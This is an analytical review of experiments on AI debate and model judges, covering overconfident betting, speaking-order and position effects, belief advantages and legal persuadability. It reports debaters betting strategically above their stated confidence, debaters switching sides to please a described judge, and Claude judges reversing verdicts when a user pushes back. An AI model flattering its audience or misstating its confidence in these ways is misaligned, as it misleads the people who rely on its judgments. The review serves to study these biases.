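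In the first condition, both copies' final bets were above 75 in 21 of 60 debates (35%). Two such forecasts can't both be right if exactly one side wins, because the two chances of winning must add up to 100%.

The closing bets were too high on average. The 120 bets averaged 75.2%, which implies about 90 wins, but 60 debates have only 60 winners. Neither copy had seen the other's closing speech when it placed its last bet, so the two could reasonably disagree about a single debate, but that can't justify so high an average. Accurate forecasts also wouldn't rise on both sides as a debate went on, because whatever improves one side's chances worsens the other's.

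Telling the copies that the odds were even eliminated debates that ended with both bets above 75, although both still ended above 50 in 37 of 60 debates. Average opening bets ranged from 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 for GPT-4o-mini, so the overall average of exactly 50.0 doesn't show that each model was well calibrated. The overall average rose to 57.1 by the end, and about half of that rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which both opened well below 50. o3-mini bet 50 at the start and end of every debate, but it may have only repeated the number in the prompt.

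### Why a debater's forecast says little about the winner

The bets may not be pure forecasts. According to the instructions for a model that later checked them, the debaters were playing for tokens, and the winner received both stakes while the loser forfeited its own. If winning only returns a debater's own stake, a larger bet can only add to its losses, so the best bet is zero. If the winner also gains an amount equal to its stake, the best bet is everything when its chance of winning is above 50% and nothing when it is below. Under either reading, 60 is not the best bet for a debater with a 60% chance of winning.

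Some debaters bet strategically. One described the debate as very close in its private notes, then bet more than 50 "to show how confident I am". Another reasoned that its copy would bet high, so it should bet the maximum. But the checking model found that 86.1% of bets in the first condition matched the confidence in the notes, while 11.6% were too high and 2.3% too low, so strategy probably explains only part of the excess.

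A debater is also poorly placed to judge who will win, because it has been told to win and hasn't seen its opponent's last speech. Asking debaters to consider how their opponent could win reduced the rise in their confidence from 11.1 points to 3.1, which suggests that the rise comes partly from focusing on one side. Their average closing bet was still 70.

More recent experiments with copies of one model had similar results, though they measured confidence in an answer instead of confidence in winning. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), confidence after the second round correlated with confidence after the first at 0.69, but with correctness at only 0.10. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with letting each copy revise its answer alone. On hard multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones when it worked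 alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after debating.

Prasad and Nguyen report no verdicts for the self-debates, so the models' bets can't be checked against winners. They used a jury of six AI judges for 60 debates between different models, with two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek's chat model. The side with the higher total of confidence scores won. The opposition won 71.7% of the debates. The judges were unanimous in only 23 debates and sometimes reached different verdicts on identical transcripts, so the researchers left the jury out of their main findings.

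If the opposition has a similar advantage in self-debates, the prompt's claim that identical copies must each have a 50% chance of winning is wrong. An opposition debater that bets 72 could be well calibrated, provided that its opponent bets 28. The two bets should still average 50, so the evidence of overconfidence still holds.

Differences in debating skill probably don't explain the opposition's advantage, because nearly every model argued each side equally often. The motions may have been easier to attack than to defend, since most proposed a specific and demanding change, such as a unified carbon market for the G20. The judges may also have preferred the status quo. The order of the speeches could also have influenced them, because their instructions list the proposition's speech first in every round. Since the two sides argued simultaneously, the same transcripts could be judged again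 with the opposition first to test this.

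## Moral and opinion questions debated in turns

Prasad and Nguyen's debaters wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared that format with debates in which the models took turns. They used moral and opinion questions, and they measured each debater's own answer beforehand. This let them examine whether speaking last or arguing for its own answer helped a debater win.

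The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Each debater faced the other three but never itself, so the findings may not fully apply when one model argues both sides.

### From 300 questions to 145

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions. Of these, 200 came from a set of moral scenarios, some with an obvious answer and some without. Another 50 were dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 were contested opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

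Each debater answered every question five times, in at most 50 words, under a prompt that ruled out neutral answers. The researchers treated the most frequent answer as the model's prior belief. They then paraphrased the questions and dropped any on which at least one of the four models changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

"Belief" here means a stable answer to a forced question. The filter makes that label more credible, but it also favours easy questions. The published examples include a personal trainer deciding whether to claim certifications they don't have and a student deciding whether to search the internet during an exam. Few models would change their answers to those, and the judge probably wouldn't either. The results may not apply to questions where a model's answer depends on the wording.

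### Choosing a side for a described judge

Before each sequential debate, the opening debater chose which side to defend. Its prompt instructed it to convince the judge, and described the judge as someone likely to reject the model's own belief, as measured earlier. In one example, the model had put duty above retribution, so the prompt described the judge as a vindictive person who liked vigilante justice.

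All four models often chose the side they had previously rejected when given such a description, but rarely did so without one. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

The same thing happened in "consultancy", where a model argues for one side and answers the judge's questions with no opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they faced an opponent.

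The prompt told the models to win, and picking the side the audience already favours is a sensible way to do that. Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as sycophancy, but it differs from giving in to a user who has asked for an honest opinion. Still, the result shows that the side a debater picks can be poor evidence of the answer it would give outside the debate.

The debaters chose sides and wrote speeches for the judge described to them, but the actual judge never received that description and had instructions to stay analytical and objective. This mismatch complicates the next finding.

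### The second speaker's advantage

In the sequential debates, each model gave three speeches of up to about 200 words. Each of the six pairings had 290 debates, two per question, with each model opening one. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, with a standard deviation of √(290 × 0.25), or 8.5. In five pairings the second speaker won far more than 145. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates.

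The second speaker has the last word and can answer all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two. But the second speaker's final speech also comes at the end of the transcript, just before the instruction to decide, so a position effect could produce the same result.

The researchers couldn't check for this by swapping the speeches, because later speeches answered earlier ones. They could change who opened only by running a new debate, and whoever spoke last in it also appeared last on the page.

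Carro and colleagues swapped the speeches in the simultaneous debates, so the judge read each one in both orders. Comparing the verdicts from the two orders would give an estimate of how much position on the page matters, and any further advantage in the sequential debates might come from having the last word. But the published win rates average the two orders, so they don't show the difference.

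Letting the opening model choose its side can also give one position the last word in both debates. Suppose the question is whether the trainer should lie about certifications, and the judge is described as admiring people who bluff. Claude Sonnet 4 opens the first debate and chooses to defend lying, so GPT-4o defends honesty. GPT-4o opens the second debate and makes the same choice, so Claude defends honesty. Each model has opened once and argued each side once, as the researchers wanted, but the model defending honesty spoke last both times.

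This could produce a second-speaker advantage even if speaking order had no effect. If openers chose the side suited to the described judge in 80% of debates, and the real judge preferred the other side 86% of the time regardless of order, the second speaker would win 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.716, or about 72% of debates. The 80% and 86% are invented, but the openers did tend to choose against their measured beliefs, and the real judge may well have shared those beliefs.

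The win counts are therefore weaker evidence for a last-word advantage than they appear. A better test would assign the sides and have each one speak last in half the debates.

### Older judges and the labels of the two sides

An earlier experiment avoided this problem by using debates written by people. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge debates from the website debate.org, where readers had voted on who argued more convincingly. They selected 1,300 debates so that each side spoke last equally often and the last speaker had won the readers' vote exactly half the time. A judge that always agreed with the readers would therefore favour neither speaking position.

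They also varied the labels for the two sides in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of debates each model awarded to the side supporting the motion. Based on the readers' verdicts, the figure would be 50 in every cell.

| Labels (for, against) | GPT-3.5, "for" side last | GPT-3.5, "against" side last | GPT-4, "for" side last | GPT-4, "against" side last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 61 | 33 | 55 | 45 |
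| P, C | 62 | 29 | 43 | 35 |
| 1, −1 | 37 | 11 | 44 | 37 |
| Pro, Con | 65 | 37 | 31 | 25 |

The paper prints "1/-1" twice in its GPT-4 results, and the last row here assumes that the second should be "Pro/Con".

Speaking last raised a side's share of wins by 26 to 34 percentage points for GPT-3.5, depending on the labels, but by only 6 to 10 points for GPT-4, so the effect in current models may not be as large as GPT-3.5's. Because these speeches also answered one another, it is as hard here as in the 2025 experiment to separate the effect of having the last word from the effect of appearing last on the page.

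The labels could matter as much as the order. With GPT-3.5, the "for" side did much worse when labelled "1" against "−1" than when labelled "A" against "B". When Liu and colleagues swapped the numbers without changing the speeches, so that the "for" side became "−1", 556 verdicts changed in its favour and only 33 changed against it. GPT-4's verdicts shifted in the same direction, with 166 changes in favour of the "for" side and 11 against it. The letters M and N had little effect on GPT-3.5, so they are a safer choice than numbers.

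### When the first speaker does better

Speaking first can be an advantage. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026), two agents argued assigned sides of a controversial topic until one convinced the other, with no separate judge. The agent that spoke first won about 68% of debates run on Llama 3.1 405B, 66% on GPT-OSS 120B, and 58% to 62% on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It had an advantage whether it argued for or against the motion.

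In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found a similar pattern in groups of three models. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model discussed multiple-choice questions in a fixed speaking order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. When the stronger model had disagreed with the weaker ones beforehand, the group chose its answer less often if it spoke after them than if it spoke before them.

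In both experiments, the debaters decided the outcome themselves. An early speech can change what the other participants argue, and only the first speaker answers without having read anyone else's answer. In debates with a separate judge, the judge reads the whole exchange at the end, and the debaters are usually told never to concede. These differences may explain why the last speaker has the advantage in judged debates and the first speaker has it here, though neither experiment tested this directly.

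A self-debate judged by a separate instance is closer to the format that Carro and colleagues used. A single-response debate has features of both, because the model that wrote the opening case also picks the winner. It is hard to predict which speaker that format would favour.

Human judges may favour the first speaker even when they only read the debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read a debate between two models about who was guilty in a detective story. The two sides took turns, giving three speeches each. Participants picked the true culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Overall, the first speaker won about 61% of the verdicts, even though its opponent had the last word.

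But there were only four stories, and each always used the same speaking order. The true side spoke first in two of them, about a missing quarterback and a stolen necklace, and second in the other two. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% on the others. The speaking order may have made those two stories easier, or they may have had clearer clues.

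The story's content could also help the false side win, because the researchers had paired each culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often thought guilty. They would need to run each story in both orders to separate the effect of order from the effect of the story's difficulty.

### How one side can win most verdicts despite an order effect

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a debater's side seems to have mattered more than the speaking order. Across all pairings, each question received 12 verdicts in sequential debates and 24 in simultaneous ones. On average, the judge chose the same side in 85.9% of a question's sequential verdicts and 84.5% of its simultaneous ones.

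These figures are presumably the share of the more common verdict, since the paper gives 50% as the lowest possible consistency. That share is above 50% even for a judge that flips a coin. Twelve flips often split 7–5 or 8–4, and whichever side gets more counts as the common verdict. For an even number of flips *n*, the average share is

1/2 + C(*n*, *n*/2) / 2^(*n*+1)

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the *n* flips. For 12 flips this is 1/2 + 924/8,192, or 61.3%. For 24 flips it is 1/2 + 2,704,156/33,554,432, or 58.1%. The judge's consistency was about 25 points above chance in both formats. In consultancy it was 77.7% over eight verdicts, against 63.7% for coin flips.

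A judge can be this consistent and still be influenced by speaking order. In the invented example below, the side the judge favours speaks first in half the debates and second in the other half.

| Favoured side speaks | Favoured side wins | Second speaker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 100% | 100% |
| First | 72% | 28% |
| Average | 86% | 64% |

The side being argued decides most of the debates, though speaking order decides some. The favoured side wins 86% of the time, close to the real figure, but its chance of winning falls by 28 percentage points when the other side speaks last. The second speaker wins 64% of the time, which over 290 debates would be about 186 wins, far more than expected by chance.

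If each side speaks last equally often and one side wins 86% of the debates, 64% is also the most that the second speaker can win. At that rate, the favoured side wins every debate in which it speaks last, so a larger order effect would reduce its wins as first speaker and bring its total below 86%. The real debates didn't have this balance, so second speakers could have a higher win rate without any order effect.

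Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but one side may also have had the better case. If the judge nearly always picks the honest trainer, the reason may be that it would have called lying wrong before the debate, or that lying is hard to defend well in 200 words. The researchers didn't record the judge's answers before it read any speeches, so consistent verdicts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

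### Whose belief helps the debater win

All four models won more often when they argued for their measured belief. The simultaneous debates give the best evidence, because each model argued both sides against every opponent and the judge read the speeches in both orders. In the sequential debates, a model arguing for its belief often also spoke second.

The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a debater with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time. In simultaneous debates, o3 was rated 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. The researchers then rated each model separately for debates in which it argued for its belief and debates in which it argued against it. Every model was rated higher when it argued for its belief.

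The paper attributes this advantage to the debater and treats it as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the debaters seem to have agreed on most of these questions. When the researchers grouped the scenarios by the moral rule at stake, they could describe the models as jointly ranking one rule above another, such as obeying the law above keeping a promise.

If both debaters think the trainer should be honest, one argues for its belief and the other argues against its own. A judge that also prefers honesty will then produce a belief advantage regardless of the quality of the speeches, because the debater arguing for its belief is also the one defending honesty.

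The judge's prompt makes this more likely. The judge had to decide which debater was more convincing, but it also had to give "the right stance", and its final answer had to name a stance. A judge that found the case for lying clever but wrong would have followed its instructions by choosing honesty.

The belief advantage also appeared in consultancy, where there was no opponent to refute a lie. The models may argue better for what they believe, but a judge who shared their beliefs would also produce this advantage.

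Questions on which the debaters disagree could separate the two. Suppose o3 thinks a doctor should pay for an uninsured patient's operation and Gemini disagrees. Each debates the same third model twice, arguing first that the doctor should pay and then that the doctor should not. The judge's own view then helps or harms o3 and Gemini equally.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that o3's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than Gemini's when both argue for the operation, and 4 points lower when both argue against it. Believing in one's side is then worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points, and the remaining (10 − 4)/2 = 3 points reflect o3's greater skill. The simultaneous debates may already include the match-ups needed for this calculation, if the debaters disagreed on enough of the 145 questions.

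The two explanations are even harder to separate in self-debate. When one model fills every role, the debater arguing for the model's measured belief is also arguing for the answer the judge would probably give without any speeches. Using a judge with the opposite measured answer would show whether that debater's speeches have an advantage beyond the judge's prior agreement.

### Better ratings for the side that loses

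Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5-chat tended to rate models' speeches more highly when they argued against the writer's measured belief. The opposite might be expected if models argued better for what they believe. The researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of speeches by the same model on the same question, one for that model's measured belief and one against it, without saying who wrote them or what the writer believed. Each of the four models wrote three pairs on each question, for a total of 1,740 pairs.

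GPT-5-chat more often preferred the speech that argued against the writing model's belief, judging it more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It chose that speech as the less attacking of the two 46.4% of the time. The models seem to have given more examples and attacked the other side a little more when they argued against their beliefs.

The researchers suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they say it is unclear whether the same applies to language models. A simpler explanation is that an unpopular position needs more support. A speech against faking certifications can simply appeal to honesty, while a speech in favour needs examples and reasons that most readers haven't considered, so it may look richer and still fail to persuade.

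The ratings came from GPT-5-chat, which compared single speeches on one quality at a time, while the verdicts came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which read whole debates and decided which stance was right. A speech can be clear and full of evidence and still lose to a better answer. The two models may also judge arguments differently, which researchers could test by having each model do both jobs.

These ratings are the part of the experiment closest to self-debate, because each pair compares one model's speeches for both sides. They suggest that a model may argue more fully for a side it would not choose. If that also holds when the model judges, and the side matching its measured belief wins, it would be hard to attribute the win to clearer writing or more evidence. The judge's prior or the merits of the answer would be more likely explanations.

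## Split court decisions with the arguments swapped

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, the legal scholar Oisin Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis had each side write its argument without seeing the other's. Because neither argument replied to the other, the two made sense in either order, unlike the speeches in a sequential debate.

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeal cases that had divided the human judges, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. The US cases came from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), which had collected decisions with one dissenting judge. OpenAI's o1 had summarised each of these cases and changed the names, since models had almost certainly seen the originals in training. Suttle and Lillis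 prepared the other ten cases in nearly the same way.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates. Each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each party in each case, working from the facts and the central legal question. It then wrote five more for each party with a summary of the real lawyers' points to draw on, for a total of 1,200 arguments across the four models.

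In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, each by a different advocate. It then reasoned step by step and named the party that a court in that country should favour, rather than the party with the better argument. The 24,000 trials used 20 judge configurations, most of them in pairs that ran the same model with more and less reasoning.

### How much the advocate matters

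If a judge ignored the arguments, every advocate would win about half its trials, because the researchers assigned advocates to parties at random. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability as the distance from an even split. For two advocates with *m*₁ and *m*₂ wins in *n* trials against each other, it is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the result is 50/200, or 0.25, which is the gap between a 75% win rate and 50%. The highest possible value is 0.5, when one advocate wins every trial. A judge's overall score is the sum of the differences in wins for all six pairs of advocates, divided by twice the total number of trials.

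The overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, it won about 60% to 63% of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the more successful advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time.

Chance pushes these scores above zero, because the formula counts a lead for either advocate as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would typically score about 0.04. All the published scores are at least twice that, so the advocates did make a difference, but the lowest scores probably overstate their effect a little. It is also hard to say how much persuasion is too much. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that no one knows whether human judges are more or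 less persuadable, because finding out would require experiments on them.

A low persuadability score can mean that the judge had a firm view of the case, or that it couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one. To distinguish these, Suttle and Lillis checked whether each judge significantly favoured one party in a case, whoever argued for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger thinking budget, did so in 13 of the 15 cases when the advocates worked from the facts alone. GPT-5-nano at its minimal reasoning setting had the lowest persuadability score. It favoured one party in 8 cases when the advocates had only the facts, and in 6 when they also had the real lawyers' points.

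The order of the arguments could explain some of these preferences. The paper describes the order as random in one place, but elsewhere it states that the party that won the real case always came first. If the order was fixed, a judge that favoured whichever argument came first would seem to favour the real winner. The three leading models didn't show this pattern, since their significant preferences matched the real court's decision in only 36% to 55% of cases.

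### What the stronger advocates did differently

With models as judges, GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same party. Both chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, but neither ranked GPT-4o last. They agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, so their judgements are a weak guide to the quality of the arguments.

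GPT-5.1 based its main point on the wording of the law in 35% of its submissions, compared with 14% for GPT-4o, which appealed to the law's purpose in 66%. Submissions that relied mainly on wording won more often. Advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, but all four argued for the same parties in the same cases, so GPT-5.1's preference for wording may have helped it. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the arguments, and its labels are rough. It matched the human label for the main point in only half of a sample of 50.

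The number of points an advocate made had no consistent effect on who won. The advocate that made more points won 43% to 45% of trials when Gemini 3 Pro judged, but 55% to 59% when the Qwen3 models did.

Suttle and Lillis also expected advocates to matter more in US cases if judges were responding to legal substance, because models know more US law than Irish law. Persuadability was higher for the US cases than the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.20 on the US cases and 0.07 on the Irish ones, which is about what coin tosses would produce with so few trials. But there were only five cases from each country, so the difference may come from those particular disputes.

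An advocate's success may also depend on who is judging. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared how four families of older open models judged the same answers to general questions. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the writer's own family than from the other judges. In a self-debate, one model writes both sides, so neither this preference nor a difference in skill between models can decide the winner. The model may still write better for one side than the other, but the persuadability measure can't detect that because it averages each advocate's results over both parties.

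### Reversing the order

To test for order effects, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 11% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge to 58% with GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning. Order tends to matter most in close contests, as *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also found. This pairing had the largest gap in skill, so flip rates could be higher when a model debates itself.

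The reversal also changed which party's name came first in the final question, so the position of the arguments may not explain every flip.

A judge can have a high flip rate without favouring either place on average. According to the paper's text, three judges consistently favoured the first place and five the second, but its table shows only two favouring the first. The third is Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available for this test. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the party in first place 51.3% of the time, which is not a significant preference.

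GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning chose the party listed first 51.3% of the time, but reversing the order changed 57.8% of its verdicts. The published percentages fit a total of 116 pairs of prompts. On that count, the same party won in both orders in 49 pairs, which gives each position one win per pair. Whichever party was listed first won both times in 35 pairs, and whichever was listed second won both times in 32. The party listed first therefore won 49 + 2 × 35 = 119 of 232 verdicts, or 51.3%.

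An average alone would make GPT-5-nano look nearly unbiased on the legal cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias as how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%. GPT-5-nano would score 0.013 on this measure. The paper's scores on a general benchmark range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.038. To avoid relying on an average alone, Shi and colleagues separately measure agreement between identical runs, agreement between the two orders, and the direction of any preference.

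GPT-5-nano may have been deciding at random, or it may have favoured the first argument in some cases and the second in others. Awuni and colleagues explain how a flip rate could help distinguish these. If a judge chooses its preferred answer with the same probability in either order, two independent readings will disagree at most 50% of the time on average. A rate clearly above 50% therefore points to an order effect. One of their judges, Gemma 2, had a rate of 79%, which is what a judge would produce if it ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time (0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79). GPT-5-nano's 57.8% could still be due to chance, because with 116 pairs it is only about 1.7 standard errors above 50%.

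### How many verdicts would have changed anyway

Suttle and Lillis used runs without arguments to estimate how often verdicts change through repetition alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual verdict in 3% of these runs, far below its flip rate of 18% when the order of the arguments was reversed. Suttle and Lillis conclude that, for almost all the judges, reversing the order changed substantially more verdicts than repetition did.

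This comparison understates repeat noise. The 3% is the chance that one run differs from the judge's usual verdict, but a flip rate compares two runs, and either can differ. If a judge gives its usual verdict with frequency *c*, two runs disagree with probability *c*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)*c*, or 2*c*(1 − *c*).

This calculation isn't in the paper but uses its figures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 is about 6%, still well below 18%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 is about 15%, above its 11% flip rate. The table gives the results and the direction of the flips for six judges, worked out in the same way as for GPT-5-nano.

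| Judge | Flip rate (%) | Pairs where whichever came first won | Pairs where whichever came second won | Usual verdict without arguments (%) | Calculated repeat noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18 | 3 | 18 | 97 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with thinking | 22 | 2 | 23 | 89 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11 | 8 | 5 | 92 | 15 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17 | 11 | 9 | 93 | 13 |
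| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 24 | 22 | 6 | 88 | 21 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58 | 35 | 32 | 72 | 40 |

Five of the 20 judges had flip rates below the calculated noise, and another five exceeded it by three points or less. The evidence that changing the order flips more verdicts than repetition does is therefore good for only some judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The calculated figures are upper limits, because *c* is an average over cases. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict in 84% of cases and tosses a coin in the other 16%. Its average *c* is 0.92, like Gemini's, but two runs disagree only 8% of the time. Gemini's repeat noise could therefore be from 8% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet's from 3% to 6%.

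Unstable verdicts tend to be concentrated in a few questions. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times, with the order varied at random. On average, about 14% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one, but for the median question the figure was only 4% or 6%, depending on the judge.

The estimates of *c* may also be too high. They are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 runs per judge, or six or seven per case. With so few runs, even a judge that tossed a coin would appear to have a *c* of about 66%. GPT-5-nano's 72% is not much higher, so its verdicts may have been close to random before it read any arguments.

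A larger problem is that the baseline prompts contained no arguments. Reading two opposed arguments could make a judge less certain, or give it a reason to settle on one verdict. Order must have had a large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, because 23 of its 25 flips favoured the second place, and noise should favour both places about equally. Yet its flip rate of 22% is barely above its calculated noise of 20%, which leaves little room for an effect of order. The judge was therefore probably steadier with arguments than the baseline implies.

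The direction of the flips also strengthens the evidence that position affects Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts. Suttle and Lillis found no significant position effect for this model (p = 0.057) because they tested the first place's share of all 232 verdicts. Most of those verdicts came from pairs in which the same party won both times, and such pairs always give each place one win. Among the 21 pairs that flipped, the second place won in 18 and the first in 3. If flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 700 tries. The pairs came from 15 cases, and flips in the same case may not be independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

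Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured how often a model's verdict changes when the same prompt, containing both sides' arguments, is repeated. They ran each of 500 US cases 20 times on three models from 2024, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided for each side at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50.4%. Pairs of contradictory answers differed in the weight they gave the arguments, and a legal expert who read them found no unsound analysis.

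These percentages aren't comparable with flip rates, because one unusual verdict in 20 was enough to count a case as unstable, and two runs of such a case would disagree only about 10% of the time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) provides a closer check on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model repeatedly judged the same pairs of answers to general questions, 5% to 10% of its verdicts flipped. That is near the calculated 6% and below the 18% that flipped in the legal cases, though the tasks were different. The best control would be to rerun the legal prompts with their arguments in the same order.

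### One advocate against itself

In the main trials, the advocates were always different models. Suttle and Lillis also ran trials in which one model argued for both parties, but only one of its arguments drew on the real lawyers' points. The table shows how often that argument won, and each cell covers about 100 trials.

| Judge | GPT-4o argued both sides (%) | GPT-5.1 argued both sides (%) |
|---|---|---|
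| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56 | 52 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat version | 68 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59 | 54 |

The better-informed argument won more often in all eight comparisons, but only DeepSeek's 68% was significant on its own. If the comparisons were independent, all eight would favor the better-informed argument by chance once in 256 tries, but they probably weren't independent, because the four judges seem to have read the same arguments. When the researchers combined the judges' verdicts, the advantage was significant for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5.1.

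The points seem to have helped the weaker advocate more, perhaps because GPT-5.1 had already thought of most of them. This is some evidence that judges respond to the content of an argument as well as its style, since the same model wrote both sides. It also suggests that when a self-debate starts from a document, one side may win because the document contains better points for it, not because the model leans toward it.

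The trials in which GPT-5.1 judged its own arguments were true self-debates. The better-informed argument won 54% of them, within the 51% to 59% range for the other judges. Self-judging made no obvious difference, but the standard error is about 5 points, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

### One-sided arguments and the judge's earlier decision

In another set of trials, each judge saw an argument for only one side. It first decided a case without arguments, then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against. This argument came either in a fresh prompt that didn't mention the earlier decision or as a user message in the same conversation, where the judge could see its own decision. The table shows how often the judge changed its verdict.

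| Judge | Fresh prompt (%) | Earlier decision visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, smaller thinking budget | 18 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with thinking | 44 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without thinking | 29 | 88 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7 | 10 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 74 | 46 |
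| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82 | 77 |

Suttle and Lillis had expected judges to stick with a decision they could see. When the decision was visible, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek did change their verdicts less often, but the Claude models changed theirs more often, by 31 to 59 percentage points. Both conditions used the same kind of arguments, so argument quality can't explain a gap that large.

The researchers attribute the Claude results to sycophancy, since a user who argues against a decision seems to want a different one. But unlike the fresh prompt, the conversation both showed the judge's decision and had a user arguing against it. Presenting the decision as another judge's, or the argument as a lawyer's submission, would help show which difference mattered.

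In Rennard and colleagues' debates, reminding models of the first score may likewise have led some to keep their scores and others to change them.

GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning was among the judges most easily swayed by a single argument, but it had the lowest persuadability when it read two. Suttle and Lillis suggest that almost any argument sways it and that it can't tell which of two is stronger, so opposing arguments cancel out and chance or the order of the arguments decides the verdict. The leading GPT and Gemini models were rarely swayed in either one-sided condition, so their low persuadability with two arguments more plausibly reflects their own view of the case.

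The judge in a self-debate always sees both sides, and a separate instance acting as judge usually has no earlier decision in its context. The fresh prompts are therefore closer to that setup than the conversations are. A single-response debate that begins with the model's own answer does keep an earlier decision in context, but the model writes the opposing case itself. These trials did not test whether Claude models would give way as readily without a user arguing against them.

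## Length, tone, citations and place on the page

In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, swapping the order of two arguments changed up to 58% of a judge's verdicts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. The older judges strongly favoured whichever answer came first, and the newer ones hardly did. But padding, emotional language and invented citations strongly affected the newer judges' choices.

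The tests come from CALM, a benchmark of biases in model judges that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. A judge reads a question and two answers, one of which counts as better, and picks one without any debate. The answers came from other models or existing datasets, so the results apply only indirectly to a model that judges its own speeches.

### Adding a cue to one answer

The experimenter records the judge's verdict on a pair of answers, then changes something that shouldn't matter and asks the judge again. Lukassen and colleagues call the added feature a cue. For some tests, GPT-4-Turbo padded an answer with redundant phrases, rewrote it in an angry tone or invented a source for it. For the position test, the experimenter swapped the order of the two answers.

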